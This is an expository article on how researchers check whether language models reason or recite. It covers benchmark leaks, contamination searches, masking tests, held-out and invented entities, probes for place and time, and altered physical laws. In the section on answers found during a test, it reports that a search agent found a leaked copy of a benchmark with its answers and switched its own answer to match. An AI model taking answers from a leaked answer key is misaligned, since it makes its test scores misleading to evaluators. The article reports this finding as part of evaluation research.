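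Answers also leak through paraphrases and translations. The German consortium behind Soofi S, another open model, meant to train it on reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the data also contained reworded test questions from the science benchmark GPQA, in English and in machine-translated German. Outsiders noticed only because the consortium had published the data. These leaks probably matter more as models improve. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that the more capable a model is, the more texts with the same meaning act like exact copies in its training.

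Dates also cause problems. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could have predicted a 2024 experiment from what scientists knew in 2023. A 2025 article that mentions the result in passing reveals it, and so does a web page dated 2023 that its author later updated to include it. A stated training cutoff doesn't exclude all such text, since a developer may use newer material in the later stages of training.

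The wording of a question can also contain a hint. A tester who asks about a drug's "unexpected" effect on sleep has already ruled out the expected effect.

### Answers that a model finds during the test

A model with web access can look up the test itself. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined the logs of three Perplexity search agents. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark covering many subjects, the agents found a copy of the benchmark with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. One agent compared its own wrong answer with the one it found there and switched. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

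Testers who want to simulate an earlier date often let the model search the web but filter the results by date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on forecasting questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. Google's filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%. The causes included updated articles, boxes of related news and wrong dates.

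They had a model make forecasts from these pages and measured its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.10 with the leaky pages and 0.24 with clean ones, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from the leaks.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a more careful system, which filters search results by date, uses a language model to check each result for later information, puts date limits on the other tools, and blocks the websites used to settle the questions. But even when no page contains later information, the order of the results can reveal it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. The top results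 were about American politics, presumably because of the attack on the Capitol in 2021. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen, time-stamped copy of the web.

### Searching the training text

When the training data are public, a tester can search them for the test items. Standard filters look for shared strings, such as 13 words in a row, so they miss reworded items. Spiesberger and colleagues instead used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. They embedded 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. A language model then judged the closest matches to each test item, counting a match as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

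They found duplicates for all the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 75.9% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. There are probably more duplicates than they found, because the judge missed some and they did not search most of the pre-training data. But their definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and a large collection of code would very likely contain an example of this.

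Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders sometimes search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked up 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the top five search results contained the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This shows only that a model could have trained on those questions. The other 86% may be online too, on pages that the search didn't return.

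Even if a test item is found in the training data, it may not have raised the model's score. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained small models on test items up to 144 times and found that the models could still forget the items if enough other training data was added. Searching the training data can therefore rule out some leaks and identify suspicious items, but it can't measure how much the leaks raised the score.

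### Asking the model to fill in a masked option

A tester can check whether a model has seen a multiple-choice exam by hiding one wrong option in a question and asking the model to restore it. Even someone who knows the subject well usually can't say exactly how the examiner worded the wrong options. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this on six models, and five of them reproduced the hidden option exactly for 13% to 21% of the questions. Some options are easy to guess, such as the missing number in a regular series, but exposure to the exam is the most likely explanation for many of the other matches.

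Their headline figure, that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorization, is much less convincing. It counts partial matches and the results of a second test, in which the model fills in one missing word of the question. Anyone can complete "water boils at 100 degrees ___" without having seen the exam. The sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, had the most partial matches, at 76.6%, but no exact ones. It also answered only 29% of a separate set of four-option questions correctly, barely better than guessing. The researchers interpret this as a special, distributed kind of memorization. A simpler explanation is that their software misread its replies, since a long reply can contain most of an option's words without matching it exactly.

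The masking test can also miss leaks. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) trained four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then tested them on the English originals. All four improved, one of them from 57.7% to 69.0%. A version of the masking test gave a clear signal for only one model at the higher levels of exposure. Another common check, which looks for text that a model gives unusually high probabilities, did no better than chance. Some of the improvement may have come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions, because the models that received the translations had more to train on. One of them had started at 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

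### Comparing items from before and after the cutoff

If a model does better on questions published before its training cutoff than on later ones, it may have memorized some of the earlier ones. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) showed that whether this gap appears depends heavily on how the questions are written. The researchers had a language model turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions that take several steps to solve. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of some of the same papers, three models scored lower after their cutoffs, though only by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On abstracts from an older collection, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after their cutoffs.

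To test whether the reworded questions hid real contamination, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier open model. They ranked a sample of 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a given answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the reworded ones.

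So the lack of a drop doesn't show that the source was missing from the training data. Remembering the source may simply not help much with the question. If so, the question suits a novel-prediction test, because it measures something other than memory.

A drop in scores on later questions is not conclusive either, because those questions may be harder. A recently published problem is also not necessarily new. According to a project page on Manifund, a research funding website, at least three of the 15 questions in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, had close variants online when the students sat the exam.

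### Asking for the law before showing the data

A tester can also ask for the answer before giving the model any evidence. This works well for scientific laws, since a model that writes down the right formula without data can't have discovered it from the data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark of 118 problems from six disciplines that includes this check. In the main test, a model receives data and has to find a formula that fits them.

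In the audit, the model receives only the names, units, descriptions and typical ranges of the quantity to be predicted and of the inputs. It gets five attempts to write the standard formula from memory. Another language model compares each attempt with the best published formula. An attempt matches if it has the same variables, exponents, number of terms and general type of formula, even if the numerical coefficients differ. Huang and colleagues count the formula as recalled if at least three of the five attempts match.

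All fourteen models recalled the formula for 11 of the problems, including the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a solution absorbs. None recalled it for 46, and only some did for the remaining 61. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas (44.1%) and GPT-4o-mini the fewest (15.3%).

Two checks suggest that the audit does measure whether models recall a formula. In the first, five experts judged a sample of 135 attempts, and their majority verdict agreed with the judging model's in 89% of cases. The second check used AI-Feynman, a set of textbook physics formulas that models ought to know. Ten OpenAI models recalled 58.8% of those on average, compared with 28.3% of the formulas in SciLaws-Bench.

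A match shows that the model didn't need the data to find the formula, so the problem can't serve as a test of discovery. It doesn't prove that the model memorized the formula, because a model that understands how light passes through a solution might derive the Beer–Lambert law from the description.

The 46 problems that no model passed are harder to interpret. Suppose a model writes the right formula in 40% of its attempts. It has about a 32% chance of getting three or more matches in five, so the audit will usually class the formula as not recalled. In the main test, the same model has up to 30 turns to try formulas on the data, and it will probably try this one and find that it fits. Disqualifying a problem after a single match would rule this one out 92% of the time. That rule would exclude more problems, but it suits a test of novelty better.

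### Removing the names

If a description is enough for a model to recall a case, a tester can try disguising the description. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind with an OpenAI model of 20 billion parameters. The model had to identify which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation, meaning a change in how scientists understood part of an existing theory. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, and the researchers constructed the other two. In the "named" condition, the researchers kept the usual names. In the "blind" condition, they replaced the names but kept the statistics on how well each account fitted the data, and in the "bare" condition they also removed the statistics.

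| Case | Named | Blind | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did far better than chance (50%) with the names and no better than chance without them. Relativity was the exception. Its formulas contain the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognizable whatever letters are used, so changing the names is not enough to disguise a famous equation.

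The researchers conclude that on these cases the model behaves as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the evidence. That explanation fits quasicrystals well, but it fits the constructed cases less easily, because the model can't have read their history and still got 83% of them right with names and 25% without. The names may have carried meaning that the model needed to understand the question, as "mass" and "velocity" do in a physics problem. A better control would replace the familiar names with new ones and explain what each one means. The overall blind score of 48% is also an average of one perfect result, on relativity, and several poor ones. Without relativity, it falls to 17 right out of 48, or 35%.

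### When the item is absent but its pattern is not

Even if a test item was nowhere in the training data, the model may have learned how to answer it from other items of the same kind. The experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Olmo 3 at first scored 66% on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. After the researchers trained it on reworded versions of half the puzzles, it scored about 86% on the originals of that half and about the same on the other half. Training on the texts in Olmo 3's data that most resembled MuSR puzzles, but were not duplicates, made hardly any difference.

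When they mixed fewer duplicates into ordinary training examples, at about the rate they had estimated for real training data, scores on the unseen puzzles were still 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training in three models. For Olmo 3, though, more than half of that gap arose because the model with clean training got worse.

Searching the training data for the unseen puzzles could not have detected this, because they weren't in it. The model had presumably learned how MuSR puzzles work in general. Testing it on something related would show whether that is a useful skill or just familiarity with one benchmark. Its score on a different set of detective stories stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because the model was close to guessing on those from the start. In programming, however, training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, a separate benchmark, from 55%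 to 67%, so there the model had learned something more general.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a model's scores on two benchmarks on the same subject, with the second chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. If the model improves on the first but not the second, it has probably learned the first test rather than the subject.

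## Testing with entities the model has not met

A model can't have memorized facts about something its training data never mentioned. If it answers questions about that thing correctly, it must have worked out the answers from what the tester told it and from more general knowledge. Researchers therefore like to test models on "held-out" entities, but they use the term for three different kinds of experiment.

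In some tests, the entities are missing only from the data used to train a probe, though the language model may have trained on thousands of pages about them. In other tests, researchers remove the entities from the language model's own training data. A tester can also invent an entity, such as a mineral called tessolite, and describe it to the model in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

| Where the entity is missing | Example | What this excludes | What it leaves open |
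|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's training data | Lyon, with a probe trained on other cities | The probe memorized Lyon's coordinates | The model memorized facts about Lyon, or words that occur near "Lyon" reveal its country |
| The model's training data | A real mineral removed from the training text | The model memorized facts about the mineral | Some text described the mineral without naming it, or the model averaged over similar minerals |
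| All existing text | Tessolite | The model had any information about it before the test | The name contains a clue, or the entity closely matches a real one |

Some researchers use the term even more loosely. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning taught models to infer from context which attribute of a subject to supply. The models could then do this for subjects held out of fine-tuning. But they had learned those subjects' attributes in pre-training, so fine-tuning had taught them a new way to access facts they already had.

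### Probes for places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama 2 models of three sizes and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations for some of the places, then tested it on the others. R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for places, and 0.79 to 0.84 for historical figures' years of death. The probes were much worse at locating places within New York City, where R² was only 0.36 even for the largest model.

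Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could predict locations well even if the model contained no map. Suppose the activations encode only which country each town is in. The probe could learn roughly where each country is from its own training examples, and then place every French town in the middle of France.

Barenholtz later calculated how well this would work. Given each place's true country, a predictor that uses the country's average coordinates has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama 2 probes. For historical figures, using only the century of death gives an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the dates span nearly 3,000 years and differences within a century hardly matter. A high R² on this data can therefore reflect very coarse knowledge.

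To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one whole country at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. An error of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had no examples from the country. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe had memorized only how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They did not rule out a hierarchy of markers that apply across national borders, such as "in Europe" or "in the tropics".

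### How much of the map is in the words

Barenholtz's static word vectors, averaged over the words in each name, captured about half of the variation in these places and dates. A probe can estimate longitude by adding up many indirect associations, some of which are easy to recognize. For example, the names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places have vectors closer to those of American universities such as Purdue.

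Averaging the word vectors in a name can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also used entity vectors. Each entity vector is a list of numbers for one Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to that article. The next table compares entity vectors with averaged word vectors from the same source and with two language models, on the entities that have an entity vector.

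| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude, longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death | Median error for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

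The entity vectors matched Pythia's R² on places and Llama 2's on dates. Llama 2 was better at picking the right country than at ordering places within it. Within countries, the correlation between its predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for one set of averaged word vectors. No method came close to ordering people correctly within centuries.

R² understates how well the language models compare with the entity vectors. For places, Pythia and the entity vectors have about the same R², but Pythia's typical error is half as large. The comparison also favors the entity vectors because their entities are already identified, while a language model has to identify each place or person from its name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

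A further analysis of the Llama 2 activations is probably the best evidence for a finer map. Barenholtz removed everything that could be predicted from a place's country and trained a new probe on what was left. Within countries, its predictions correlated with true position at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, much higher than for the original probe. The original probe presumably missed these differences because nearly all of the variation is between countries. When Barenholtz also removed whatever the word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama 2 contains some information about where places are within countries that these word vectors lack.

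Barenholtz claims only that successful decoding can't show that language models have a world model, not that they lack one. The largest model in the comparison had 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and larger ones may do better. On the other hand, averaged word vectors ignore word order and combine all the senses of a word, so they understate how much a richer record of word associations could explain. The experiments also don't test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds.

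There is a mathematical reason to expect such structure in word statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that word vectors trained on text with this symmetry will arrange the months in a circle, and they derive similar shapes for other words. The circle remains even if every sentence that mentions two months is deleted, which they show is expected if a hidden variable controls which words occur together. For months, that variable could be the season, since "snow" and "harvest" each appear more often with some months than with others.

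A network can therefore acquire a rough map or calendar from word associations, without any mechanism for reasoning about space or time. These associations still carry information about how the world is arranged, because people write about the world. It is a separate question whether a model can use that information to answer questions that the associations don't already settle.

### Holding out continents and centuries

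A random split leaves most of a held-out item's related items in the training data. If Lyon is held out but Paris and Marseille are not, the probe can estimate Lyon's position just from the information that it is French. Barenholtz therefore held out each of five continents in turn. Every method then had a negative R², meaning it did worse than always answering with the average position of the held-out places. For Llama 2, R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude.

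Failing this test doesn't prove that a model has no map, because the test is very demanding. With the Americas held out, nearly all of the probe's training examples lie east of the Atlantic, yet it has to predict longitudes far to the west. The probe receives 4,096 numbers from Llama 2 for each name, and many different ways of converting those numbers to coordinates would fit the training examples about equally well. The probe could therefore easily get the Americas' positions wrong even if the model's own map had them right. Gurnee and Tegmark's held-out countries had neighbours in the training data, which may be why their probes did better.

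The results for dates support this reading. Barenholtz divided the historical figures by year of death into five periods with equal numbers of people and held out each period in turn. R² was 0.19 for Llama 2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for every set of static vectors. Llama 2's median error was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 years for the latest, but between 97 and 133 years for the three in the middle, about the same as the 101 years with a random split. The probe could fill a gap between periods it was trained on but could not extend the timeline beyond them. The static vectors had the same pattern with larger errors, so the pattern doesn't distinguish a timeline from word associations.

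Chemists who use text to predict the properties of elements face the same difficulty. In *Element 2 Vec*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) turn each element's Wikipedia page into a list of numbers, then train a predictor on elements for which a property is known and apply it to the rest. This may be useful for filling gaps in a database. But if germanium were held out, the predictor would still receive numbers made from germanium's page, which may well mention the property in question or a closely related one. Mendeleev predicted germanium's properties without any such description. To test what a language model can work out, researchers need some control over what it has read.

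### Training a model without names

Removing a few entities from a large collection of text is difficult because pages about other subjects mention them in passing. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) removed names of all kinds instead of just a few. Before training, they used software to replace the names of people, places and organizations with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each placeholder stood for the same name throughout a document but could stand for a different name in another document, so the models could learn how biographies are written without learning who each one was about. They also trained identical models on the original text for comparison.

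One pair of models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 billion tokens. Without any supporting text, the ordinary model answered 33.4% of questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, and the model trained on placeholders answered 1.8%. Part of this gap was inevitable, because the procedure also replaces the names in the test questions, and no model can say where PERSON1 was born without some information about PERSON1. When given the passage containing the answer, the placeholder model did slightly better than the ordinary one, answering 59.8% against 55.9%.

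So a model can learn to use facts about unfamiliar people without first memorizing facts about familiar ones. But finding an answer in a passage mainly tests reading. A stronger test would give the model some facts about PERSON1 and ask for others that it could infer only by knowing how the world works. For example, if PERSON1 was a surgeon in 1820, did their patients have general anaesthesia?

The software also missed between 10% and 13% of the names, and it left dates and numbers in place. A description can identify a person even when the name is removed. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the birthplace of the 44th president of the world's most powerful country. A tester who relies on this method should search the processed text for each test entity's name and usual descriptions.

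### The hidden city

Another approach is to give a real entity a code name. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on examples that gave only the distances and compass directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, and the other code names stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers chose known cities at least 2,000 km from the coded place, so that a close neighbour would not reveal the answer. They also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them exactly with figures from its pre-training.

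In training, the models were never told what any code name stood for. Yet when asked directly, the fine-tuned models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions about the city's country and food without writing out any reasoning. When the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct dish a probability of 57%. To check whether the models simply favoured answers such as "Paris", the researchers measured how often they gave the same answer for other code names. The models were consistently more likely to give an answer for the code name it matched than for the others.

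GPT-3.5 essentially failed at this when the distances were in the prompt instead, although the researchers supplied no more than 200 examples and did not let it reason in writing. Fine-tuning had therefore combined information from thousands of examples, none of which was enough by itself, and verbatim recall can't explain that. But the model already had plenty of information about Paris, so it only had to find the familiar city that best fitted the distances. The answers about food and country are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from memory once the model has linked the code name to Paris.

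In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what fine-tuning changes inside a model in this task and several others. They fine-tuned only a small addition to one layer of Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The addition pushed the activations along nearly the same line regardless of the text. The researchers then trained a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, to add to the activations for the code name instead. It did as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better on the tests. They suggest that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, for example, connected to everything it has learned about Tokyo, and that training steers the code name towards it.

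That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The obvious candidate for the vector is the difference between the activations for the real name and for the code name, but the trained vectors did not resemble it. Retraining from a different random start produced a rather different vector. Still, if adding a single vector is enough, the experiment is better evidence that a model can recognize a familiar thing from indirect clues than that it can reason about an unfamiliar one.

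Treutlein and colleagues also ran a version with mathematical functions, which is closer to a test with new entities. They trained models on pairs of inputs and outputs for functions with random six-letter names, and the models could then write definitions for many of the functions. The models did well even with functions such as x + 883, which probably have few if any examples in ordinary text. They were much less successful at combining two learned functions, beating the baseline by only 6% when one function was applied to the output of another.

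### New cities in the Atlantic

A model can't link a new city to a stored entry if the city matches no existing one. To test with such cities, *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) built a small world from the positions of 5,075 real cities. Each city had an arbitrary code such as c_0865, and the network received neither names nor coordinates. It trained on seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or whether the lines between two pairs cross. After training, its activations contained a recognizable map of the world.

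Park then added 100 invented cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called Atlantis, that were not in the original training data. Park fine-tuned the network on only one kind of question about these cities, mixed with old examples to prevent forgetting and a small set of examples from all the tasks. If the network stores a single position for each city and uses it for every task, learning where the Atlantis cities are from angles should also help it calculate distances.

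Fine-tuning the network on angle questions about Atlantis improved its answers on all the other tasks, while fine-tuning it on distance questions improved only its answers about distances. Park also fine-tuned the network on every possible pair of tasks. Whenever a pair gave worse results than the better of its two tasks alone, one of the two tasks was distance.

A probe trained on 4,000 of the ordinary cities helps to explain this. After fine-tuning without distance questions, the probe located the Atlantis cities fairly well, so the network had added them to its existing map. After fine-tuning that included distance questions, the probe's errors were nearly ten times as large. Atlantis's location in the ocean did not cause these errors, since the probe located its cities as well as any others when Park trained another network with Atlantis included from the start.

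A network can therefore have a good map and still fail to add a new city to it. A tester who fine-tuned only on distances would have concluded that the network had seven separate skills and no shared map, when it did have a shared map of the original cities. Park's network is small and the study doesn't explain what is special about distance, so the same task may not cause this failure in a large language model. But the experiment is a good reason to introduce a new entity in more than one way before treating a failure as evidence against a world model.

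### Invented events and narrow wording

Fine-tuning on invented material can also raise scores for the wrong reason. The documents in *FictionalQA* describe invented events in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. A model wrote the documents and the questions about them, and the researchers discarded the questions that the model could answer without the documents. They then trained other models on the documents about two-thirds of the events.

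Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those events rose, as expected, but it rose almost as much on questions about the remaining events, which the models had not trained on. The models may have learned the kinds of names and details that the writing model tended to invent, or the events may have overlapped more than the researchers intended. The researchers conclude that they can't cleanly separate learned facts from learned style. A tester can account for this by leaving some invented entities out of the fine-tuning and asking about them too. Only the difference in score between the included and excluded entities is evidence of learning about particular entities.

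The opposite error is to conclude that a model can't reason about an entity when it has only learned a sentence pattern. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, studied this with very small networks and artificial text. They created 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, and ten templates, each a random background sequence with two slots for a fact's tokens. They varied how many templates each fact appeared in during training.

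When facts appeared in only one or two templates, the networks recalled them almost perfectly in those templates but often failed in new ones. In some versions of the experiment, further training did not help. The failure was severe when the position of the slots varied between templates and mild when it stayed the same. The networks took longer to learn facts that appeared in nine of the ten templates, but they eventually recalled those facts in the tenth. After a short training run, an intermediate number of templates worked best.

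*FictionalQA* reports a similar result with real language models. The models improved most on the questions when trained on varied documents, and least when trained on organized lists of the facts about each event, even though they had almost memorized the lists. A tester who fine-tunes a model on tessolite should therefore describe tessolite in many ways. Before asking the model to infer anything, the tester should check that it can answer simple, unfamiliarly worded questions about the description.

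### Building the test

Putting the description in the prompt is often simpler, because the tester then knows exactly what the model has been told. The tester can also measure how much the model relies on memory by writing each item twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. *SynthWorlds* (2025) does this for whole collections of documents. The score with real names minus the score with invented names indicates how much remembered facts contribute. If a model scores 80% on questions about real companies and 55% on the same questions about invented ones, the 55% is the relevant score for a novel-prediction test.

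Invented names should not contain clues about the things they name. Barenholtz also trained probes on the input to the first layer. The network has processed nothing at that point, so the only information available is the last token of the name, which is usually a fragment. R² was still about 0.5 for latitude and slightly higher for longitude, so the ending of a place name evidently contains a good deal of information about where the place is. A model might guess that an invented "Velnograd" has cold winters without using anything else in the prompt. Using arbitrary codes as names avoids this, as does assigning the names at random and repeating the test with the names swapped.

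The tester should hold out whole groups of entities, not random members of every group. For minerals, that could mean leaving out a complete chemical family, so that the model can't copy the properties of a closely related mineral. Ideally, some groups would lie between familiar ones and others beyond them, and the tester would score the two kinds separately. Barenholtz's results for dates show how different those scores can be, which a single average would hide.

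Researchers should also give the same questions to a word-association baseline. For real entities, the baseline can use static vectors for the names, preferably with each name already matched to its entity. For invented entities, it can use the words of the description. If a prompt describes tessolite as a glassy crystal used in cutting tools, those words suggest a hard mineral, and a simple statistical model trained on descriptions of real minerals would probably get the hardness about right. Questions that the baseline answers correctly are of little use for detecting a world model, even when the entity is new.

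Finally, the tester should ask for several linked properties of each entity and check that the answers are consistent. Suppose the tester tells the model that Site 40718 is an island on the equator at 30° west. One degree along the equator is about 111 km, so the island is about 5,400 km from Quito in Ecuador and 4,400 km from Libreville in Gabon. Both cities are almost on the equator, on opposite sides of the island, so the two distances should add up to about 9,800 km, the distance between the cities. The Sun should also be highest there two hours later than in Greenwich, and day and night should be about equally long all year.

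A model could get any one of these answers from a rule of thumb, but getting all of them right, and consistent with one another, is much harder without something that works like a map. The site must not resemble a real place too closely, or the model could recall all the answers from memory, as it could with the food of City 50337.

Consistency and accuracy need separate scores. If a model mistakenly puts the island at 40° west, every answer that depends on longitude will be wrong, but its distances to Quito and Libreville will still add up to 9,800 km, and its midday will still be two hours and 40 minutes after Greenwich's, as it should be at 40° west. This model has the wrong location but relates location, distance and time correctly. Another model might give the right distance to Quito, a distance to Libreville that is 3,000 km too long, and a time for midday that fits neither. It would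 get one more answer right than the first model, but its answers would be much weaker evidence of a world model.

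## Testing with altered facts and altered laws

A tester can ask about something invented, such as a made-up island, so that the model has no remembered answer. The tester can also ask about a familiar thing but change one of its properties, or a law it obeys, so that the remembered answer is wrong. Suppose the tester says that ice is denser than water and asks where the ice cubes in a glass of water will end up. A model that repeats what it has read will put them at the top, while one that works through the change will put them at the bottom.

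Such questions are useful because the tester knows in advance which answer a model will give if it is reciting. A wrong answer about tessolite could have many causes, but the answer "at the top" suggests that the model is reciting from memory.

### Gravity with a different exponent

Newton's law of gravity is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. Suppose a tester changes the exponent, so that F = G′m₁m₂/r^1.5. (The new constant G′ needs different units so that the result is still a force.) When the distance doubles, r^1.5 grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.83, so the force falls to about 35% of its original value. A model that recites Newton's law will output 25%. An answer of 50% would also be wrong, but it would suggest a calculation error rather than recitation.

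Anyone with a calculator can put 2 into r^1.5, so a good test also asks about less direct consequences. To stay in a circular orbit at speed v, a planet needs an acceleration of v²/r towards the Sun. If k is G′ times the Sun's mass, then

v²/r = k/r^1.5, and so v² = k/r^0.5.

The planet's year is 2πr/v, which therefore grows as r^1.25. Under the real law it grows as r^1.5.

| Question | Real law | Altered law |
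|---|---|---|
| Force when one mass doubles | 2 times as strong | 2 times as strong |
| Force when the distance doubles | 0.25 times as strong | 0.35 times as strong |
| Year of a planet four times as far from the Sun | 8 times as long | 5.7 times as long |
| Speed needed to escape, compared with the speed of a circular orbit | 1.41 times | 2 times |

The question about doubling a mass can't detect recitation, because its answer is the same under both laws, but the other three questions can. The altered law would also change the shape of the orbits. A planet in a nearly circular orbit would return to its closest point to the Sun after about 294 degrees, instead of 360 degrees as under the real law, so its path would not form a closed ellipse.

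### Paired tasks in 2023

The best-known study of this kind, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest because its models are more than three years old. It tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each with a usual version and at least one altered version that called for the same kind of reasoning under a different rule. In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 10 and in other bases. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. A model that adds in base 10 instead will answer 62.

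A model might also answer 62 because it misunderstood the instruction or ignored it. To check for this, the researchers asked a much easier question that depends on the same altered rule. For base 9, they asked for the next whole number, such as the one after 28, which is 30. These are some of GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Altered rule | Usual version | Altered version | Easy check |
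|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out what a Python program does | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Placing objects on a map | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises rewritten to be false | 99% | 83% | 97% |

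Half of the chess openings were legal, so a score of 54% is hardly better than guessing. GPT-4 could evidently identify where the knights and bishops now stood, but it couldn't use that to judge whether four moves of play were legal.

The results for other bases also suggest that GPT-4 relies on memory. It did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so they are more common in its training data. As the numbers got longer, its accuracy fell much faster in the other bases than in base 10.

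But GPT-4 did much better when it was given worked examples. In base 8, a single example raised its score from 60% to 97%. In base 9, 16 examples raised it from 39% to 88%. Wu and colleagues emphasize that the gap did not close completely, but it shrank by about four-fifths in base 9, and 16 examples are too few to teach addition from nothing. GPT-4 probably had a fairly general method of adding that it often failed to use without examples. Across tasks, models that did better on the usual version generally did better on the altered one too, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can occur together.

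They also point out that an altered task may be harder than the original. A musician asked for a note from a famous melody in an unusual key might recall the note in the familiar key and then transpose it, which takes an extra step. A lower score on the altered task would then partly reflect that extra step.

### Finding the altered law by experiment

Newer tests often hide the altered law, so a model has to discover it before applying it. For *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) started from 12 real laws, including those of gravity, refraction and radioactive decay. They changed one or two parts of each law, such as an exponent or a plus sign, to make an "easy" version, then made one or two further changes for a "medium" version and one or two more for a "hard" one. This produced 108 altered laws. Huang and colleagues give gravity with an exponent of 1.5 as an example of such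 a change.

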